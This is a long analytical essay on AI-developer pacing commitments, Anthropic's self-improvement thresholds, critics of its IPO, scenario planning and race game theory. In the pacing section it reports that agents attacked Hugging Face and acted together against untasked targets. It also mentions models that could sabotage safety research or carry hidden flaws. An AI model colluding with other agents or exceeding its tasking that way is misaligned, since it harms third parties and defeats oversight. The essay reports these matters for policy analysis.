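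Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on competitors. It will try to meet the industry-wide standards when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, objects that a company never has to keep such pledges if even one rival refuses. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. But that freedom can't serve as a trigger, because it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause.

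### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

The threshold of two years' progress in one has already proved hard to apply. As first written in February, it could have meant doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the overall rate. The difference is large, since its research staff had estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive.

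In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from her colleagues' study and the policy that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR itself said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed it.

Even with METR's figures, whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on how one reads the rule. If any doubling in the pace counts, Anthropic is at the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, it is just short, because METR guesses that AI supplied 80% of the increase, which would make the pace 1.8 times the old one. The baseline also matters, because the policy refers to progress in 2018–2024, while METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025. The industry as a whole was probably moving faster in that later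 period, so doubling that pace would more than double the policy's baseline.

In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to release a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside the company and where the company stood against its policy. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Outsiders also need to know which safeguards are ready. 80,000 Hours explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the line, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In April the company counted launching its ambitious security projects as a goal achieved and set new goals for the work itself. A project that has only started doesn't protect anything yet, so a security trigger should require a working defence by a given date.

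### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

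He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when more than a few researchers called for one, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful AI. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
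- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

The second step could be a set of shared triggers. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before advancing a model beyond a certain level of ability.

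The September essay followed months of discussion about slowing AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar call in June, that Sam Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. Rivals' leaders responded to the essay within a day, but they did not all endorse the same thing.

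| Who | What they supported | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing in general, and evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI | His one firm promise was the evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | The details "need working through" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Research itself is unlikely to slow |

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk had a reservation about a slowdown and thought companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would do little about AI that speeds up research inside the company. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

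The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of models. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether competition regulators would allow rivals to slow down together, since an agreement to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants governments to host the talks and grant limited exemptions from competition law for safety.

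OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. Besides the pause in training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September while the company added new safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It slowed down without waiting for rivals, but only after its own agents had broken into another company.

### The delayed training run

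On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what the company has already done voluntarily, including this delay, and proposes five elements of a law on advanced AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If abilities double every four months, a rival that kept going for those six weeks would increase its models' abilities by about 27%.

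The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also held back general releases of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. The internal postponement may matter more for self-improvement, because a model can speed up research without being released.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches accepts that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the products for sale arrived on schedule.

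As a trigger, the delay has a clear action and decision-maker, but no public observation that would end it. Anthropic could fix this by listing the security and alignment work it must finish before pre-training starts and letting its outside evaluators confirm that the work is done. Their ability to confirm it would depend on how much they can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

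Anthropic's other new measure is more specific. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, so the company still has to judge which research qualifies. Amodei wants the law to impose a 60- to 90-day version of this restriction on every leading developer.

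A fixed wait between model generations slows progress only a little at today's speed, but slows it more as progress accelerates. If generations are six months apart, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the gap. If they are two weeks apart, it doubles the gap. If each generation depends on the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait four. In practice, the developer could keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow by less than this.

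In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to become overwhelmingly powerful once self-improvement takes off. The waits would add up to 84 days, in which people would have to study six new kinds of model, each harder to understand than the last. The proposed legal minimum would give them 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen them.

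### What a developer will do alone

These decisions show roughly where Anthropic draws the line between acting alone and waiting for others.

| Change | On what condition |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, stronger security, more safety staff | None |
| A training delay of six weeks or more | None |
| A 14-day wait before new models help with research | None |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | A law that binds every leading American developer |
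| Meeting the full industry-wide safety standards | Confidence that relevant rivals do the same |
| Limits on the overall rate of progress | Agreement among developers, with government help |
| A worldwide slowdown | An agreement that governments can verify |

Much of the pattern arises because waiting reduces a developer's lead. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 14-day delay uses up about a sixth of that lead, a six-week delay almost half, and a 90-day delay all of it. If every rival waits as well, the lead stays the same. So a developer can accept a short delay on its own, but would want a long one to bind everyone.

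A developer seems more willing to sacrifice its lead for a demonstrated danger than for a forecast one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. That was a larger sacrifice than the six weeks, but Anthropic made it alone because it had found a specific danger, the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. Waiting for a demonstrated danger is a problem with self-improvement, because the developer may have used up the lead time it needed by the time the danger is clear.

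One promise does not depend on what rivals do. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would realize this in time, and Amodei names no result that would persuade him. Anthropic already tests its auditors on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden flaws, so it could commit to stopping larger training runs if the auditors failed to find a set share of those flaws in two successive generations of models.

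## Does planning with scenarios improve decisions, and what distorts it in an AI company?

A developer can write good scenarios and still decide badly, either because the exercise misleads its leaders or because they have reasons to prefer one answer. Large companies have planned with scenarios for over fifty years, so we have some evidence from outside AI on how well the method works.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

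Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell, described the method's most famous success in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). His team's first scenarios, in 1971, set out uncertainties that managers already knew about, and the managers had little use for them. In 1972 the team instead worked out what would have to be true for oil to stay cheap and plentiful, as most of Shell assumed. It concluded that this would take three "miracles" at once. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supplies, and within a few months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

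Wack himself claims less for the scenarios than admirers who credit them with Shell's success later in the decade. He reports that no more than about a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the shock. Shell also bought into Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business in 1973 and lost heavily on it. Others had seen the danger without Shell's method, including James Akins, an American diplomat who published *The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here* six months before the war.

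Shell is only one company, and this account of its history comes from the man who ran the scenarios, so it can't show what Shell would have done without them. It does suggest that listing uncertainties achieves less than challenging a comfortable assumption, as assumption-based planning tries to do.

### What experiments and company comparisons show

Scenarios might help with overconfidence, and experiments can test this by comparing people's judgements with and without them. Russo and Schoemaker (1992), in *Managing Overconfidence*, asked managers in several industries for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, and about half the ranges missed it. If errors follow a bell curve, those ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

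In experiments reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked people to give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios. The ranges generally widened. That is probably an improvement, since most people's ranges start too narrow, but it doesn't show that a company would make better decisions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can also do harm. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes having experts work through detailed scenarios for possible futures of Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one, because each scenario had made its own outcome seem more likely. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

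Tversky and Kahneman had shown a related effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14%. A second group, asked how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen, gave an average of 0.47%. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

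Suppose the illustrative developer has three teams write one scenario each. Its managers then assign probabilities of 0.3 to a stall, 0.6 to compounding gains and 0.5 to self-improvement. These add up to 1.4, and dividing each by that total gives 0.21, 0.43 and 0.36. Self-improvement has gained six percentage points from good writing alone, and the hedged mainline build now leads the unhedged one by almost two points, after trailing by half a point. The developer can reduce this effect by collecting probabilities before anyone writes the scenarios and asking for a reason for any later change.

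Studies that compare firms measure financial performance, which companies care about most, but they are weak evidence that planning causes it. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, studied British water companies and IT consultancies and found some link between scenario planning and financial results, though they called the work exploratory. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*, rated about 80 multinationals in 2008 on whether their foresight work matched their needs. By 2015 the well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as fast. But nobody assigned firms to plan well or badly, and a well-managed company is likely to both plan better and earn more. Rohrbeck and Kum's results also cover foresight as a whole, which includes much besides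 scenario planning.

There is fair evidence that scenarios change what people believe, but much weaker evidence that they make companies more successful. That is enough to justify a small scenario exercise, but having done one is not a reason for a developer to take larger risks.

### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

Unlike Shell's scenarios, which had no effect on whether war broke out, an AI developer's forecasts can affect the rate of progress they predict. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money to buy compute, which speeds up progress.

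Suppose the chance of self-improvement is 0.15 + 0.5 × *f*, where *f* is the probability that investors assign to it. If investors assign it 0.3, the chance is 0.3 and their forecast is right. If a developer persuades them that the probability is 0.6, the chance rises by half, to 0.45, which is still lower than the developer's forecast.

Anthropic has offered investors this kind of forecast for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's October 2026 filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes the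 filing's claim that each new version "directly accelerates development of the next". Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

It is hard to tell how much money such claims attract, because investors could also see revenue growing 14-fold in a year. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after it disclosed some of its finances. This suggests that these investors care about sales and costs at least as much as they care about predictions.

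A forecast can also make the outcome it describes less likely, if the warning delays funding or leads governments to restrict training. When Sam Altman put off OpenAI's share sale in September, he cited AI safety and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable.

Hiring creates a similar loop inside the company. Suppose 30% of AI researchers expect self-improvement soon, and they are three times as likely as other researchers to join a particular developer. About 56% of its research staff will then expect it, even if nobody changes their mind after arriving. If the developer polls its researchers about the future of AI, the results will partly reflect whom it has hired.

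### When leaders want one scenario to be true

Leaders can find a reason to keep building models in any of the three scenarios. If progress is about to stall, building the next model is fairly safe. If gains are compounding, the company must keep up with its rivals. If self-improvement is near, a careful company should get there first. A plan that seems right in every scenario may be robust, but its supporters may also be choosing reasons to fit it.

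Anthropic's S-1 filing describes using Claude models for research as both an advantage and a danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a badly behaved model could undermine that work or the training of later models. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that models could pass on flaws that are hard to find or fix. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI progress could also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

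Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of what their leaders believe. Readers also disagree about this one. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A planner would need the probabilities Anthropic assigns to the advantage and to the danger.

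On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signers include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* later reported more than 1,000 signers.

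The Center makes three charges against Anthropic. The first is that the company presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, and the filing confirms this. The second is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers didn't, which is also true, though Anthropic has given its reasons. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York. This is harder to judge, because a company can object to a clause for good or bad reasons. The number and fame of the signers add little evidence for any of the charges, since few signers have inside knowledge of the company.

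People with inside knowledge are worried too. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives did not understand how severe the risks were.

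Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the report is good evidence that people inside the companies seriously disagree, and a single mainline plan can easily hide that disagreement.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us", citing its delayed training run. Neither company directly addressed the fear about executives' motives, though Anthropic's delay is some evidence against it.

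Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the Center's statement. A week later, in a post answering an article about a different dispute, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. The Straits Times notes that he didn't say where the limits should be set. A planner would need to know this, because what he wrote is compatible with almost any amount of automation short of the whole process.

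### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Other critics think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused it of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he believes it wants regulation to hold back competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. After Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement, Outlook Business quoted Sacks telling the company, "you want the government to save us from... you".

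Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI hype, thinks the talk of a pause was meant for investors. He called it "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the companies don't plan to take. The timing is consistent with his view, since Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to go public, and its essay appeared three days later. Fortune (2026) also noted the timing.

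But Anthropic had been warning about rapid AI progress since at least 2023, so the June essay would not have been surprising even without a share sale that year. Marcus's accusation has also become weaker since June, because delaying a training run by six weeks or more is a sacrifice. It still applies to the larger pause, which Anthropic offered only on condition that no rival used it to get ahead. Few people expect that condition to be met soon.

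OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to explain as marketing. Mother Jones reports that in November OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic. A company that wanted to excite investors about self-improvement would have little reason to publish that.

Sacks and the Center for AI Safety both point out that Anthropic is building what it warns about. Sacks concludes that the warning is insincere, while the Center concludes that it is reckless to build the technology. The company's motives can't settle which is right, because a warning can help to sell shares and still be true. A developer's planners should judge a forecast by its evidence and track record, and use motives only to decide how closely to check it.

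### Who pays for a slower plan

Even leaders who wanted to slow down would still be bound by contracts they signed when they expected to go fast. Suppose a developer pays $60 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for research. If it paused that research for six months and could return the chips, it would save $15 billion. If it also lost $10 billion in sales, it would still be $5 billion ahead. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would have to pay for the chips anyway, so it would save nothing and lose the $10 billion. It could use the idle chips for safety research, but that wouldn't bring in money to cover the contract.

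Anthropic's long-term compute contracts make its plans less responsive to evidence, because a contract for 2030 also determines how expensive it will be to slow down that year.

Investors have less direct power over Anthropic than over most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So outside shareholders can't force the company to go faster, but the people who can decide to slow down also run it or own shares in it.

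Shareholders' influence comes mainly from Anthropic's need for more money. If Anthropic raised $50 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, it would give up about 2.4% of the company. If a slower plan lowered the valuation to $1.5 trillion, it would give up 3.2%, a small enough difference to accept. At $500 billion it would give up 9%, and investors might refuse to buy. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the day of the Axios report. There is no evidence that the report caused the fall, but executives who watch the price may conclude that it did.

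### How two sensible plans can make both companies worse off

Rivals add a pressure that would remain even without debts or shareholders. Suppose two developers share a market worth 160 points. If both choose the same pace, each gets 80. If one goes fast while the other holds back, the fast one gets 120 and the slow one 40. A disaster would cost each of them 100 points, and its probability is 5% if both hold back, 20% if one goes fast, and 35% if both do. Subtracting the expected loss gives these payoffs, with company A's first:

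| | B holds back | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 75, 75 | 20, 100 |
| A goes fast | 100, 20 | 45, 45 |

Whatever B does, A gains 25 points by going fast, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 45 points each, when they would have got 75 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has planned badly, and better scenarios wouldn't help, because each already knows what the other will do.

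Going fast gains a company 40 more points of the market but raises the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, so holding back becomes the better choice for each company once it would lose more than about 267 points in a disaster. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone should presumably put the loss far higher. This is why critics find it hard to reconcile Anthropic's warnings with its pace.

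Anthropic could answer that the 15-point figure is wrong. If a rival is going fast anyway, holding back might reduce the risk only from 35% to 33%. The loss from a disaster would then have to be 2,000 points before it made sense to hold back alone. The disagreement is largely about how much holding back reduces the risk, which depends on how careful the rival is and how far behind. A developer that uses this argument should write down its estimate of that reduction, since every company in the race could excuse itself with the same reasoning.

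The company's books may also understate the loss, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, even if the people it harms lose much more. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the most a company can lose is 200 points, going fast remains its best financial choice even when the harm to everyone else is a thousand times greater.

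An agreement can change the payoffs in the table by penalizing companies that go fast. If every violation is caught, a penalty of more than 25 points would make holding back the better choice for each company. The penalty has to exceed 50 points if inspectors catch only half of the violations, and 100 if they catch a quarter. Outside evaluators with good access can help catch more violations, which lets an agreement work with smaller penalties even if the evaluators have no power to punish anyone themselves.

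Companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly may need no formal penalty. If A breaks an informal agreement, it gains 25 points once, but B then goes fast too and A loses 30 points in every later round. Keeping the agreement pays if the chance of another round is above about 45%. Informal agreements may therefore hold under compounding gains, when new models keep arriving and rivals can respond. They are most likely to fail under self-improvement, because a company that thinks it is about to gain a permanent lead doesn't expect a later round. The two companies also need an agreement most in that scenario, so binding law or inspection would have to be in place beforehand.

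### Scoring forecasts

One remedy for distorted forecasts is to write down probabilities with dates and score them later. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Clark's forecast would also need a judge and a definition of "fully", because a model that trained its successor while people approved each stage could count either way.

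A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a manager gives 60% to each of 20 unrelated events and eight of them happen. The expected number was 12, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the result suggests that the manager's estimates were too high but could be bad luck. If 40 out of 100 happened, luck would be a very poor explanation. A developer should therefore score many short-term forecasts, such as next quarter's revenue, the result of a training run or the completion date of a security project. If the managers who want more chips always overestimate revenue, finance can adjust their next estimate.

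There is decent evidence that practice and feedback improve forecasting. In a large forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. However, most of the questions resolved within a year, and a forecaster's good record on next quarter's sales is only weak evidence that they will be right about AI self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose judgement about advanced AI to trust.

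They also want forecasts of how a decision would change an outcome. A board learns less from a 30% chance of self-improvement than from an estimate that delaying a training run by three months would cut the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 4%. Such forecasts are harder to score, because the company makes only one of the two choices and never sees what would have happened under the other.

### Paying people to attack the plan

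A developer can also pay a team to argue that its mainline plan will fail. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, Charles Schwenk found that groups tended to decide better when someone criticised an expert's plan than when they received the plan without criticism. But Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people who truly disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people pretending to disagree. The Axios report suggests that both companies already have plenty of real dissenters. It would make sense to recruit some of them for the team, along with people who think progress is about to stall.

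The team needs access to the contracts and internal test results, and its members' pay shouldn't depend on whether managers like their conclusions. It could report to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring the chief executive to reply in writing within 30 days would make the team's criticism harder to ignore. For the illustrative developer, the team's first task might be to describe how the mainline build would bankrupt the company if progress stalled, and its second to show how the hedges could fail if AI began improving itself.

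If team members hold shares in the developer, their savings depend on it, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. The developer could pay them in cash instead, but they would probably still hope to get another job there later.

### How independent is outside review?

Outsiders have fewer such ties, but they depend on the company for information. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees access much like its own staff's. Anthropic decides how much access those employees get, whereas a bank can't choose what its examiners see. One co-author of METR's study of Anthropic received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR now requires people in that position to step aside, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

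Other critics may hold back for financial reasons. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders fund most of the AI safety field, and that researchers withhold criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. The Center was campaigning against Anthropic when it wrote this, so its claim about funding needs checking. But the concern will grow if the co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, because many of the people best qualified to review Anthropic could come to depend on the co-founders' donations.

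Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that several kinds of institution share the work. Such independence has become hard to achieve. Even their own study relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of its first draft, though the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

An outside reviewer would be most useful if it could see the original forecasts as well as the final plan. It could then check whether a developer changed its probabilities because of new evidence or after signing a contract that made sense only if they were higher. The developer could give the reviewer a sealed copy of its forecasts each quarter and agree to publish the scores after two years, when the details would be less useful to competitors.
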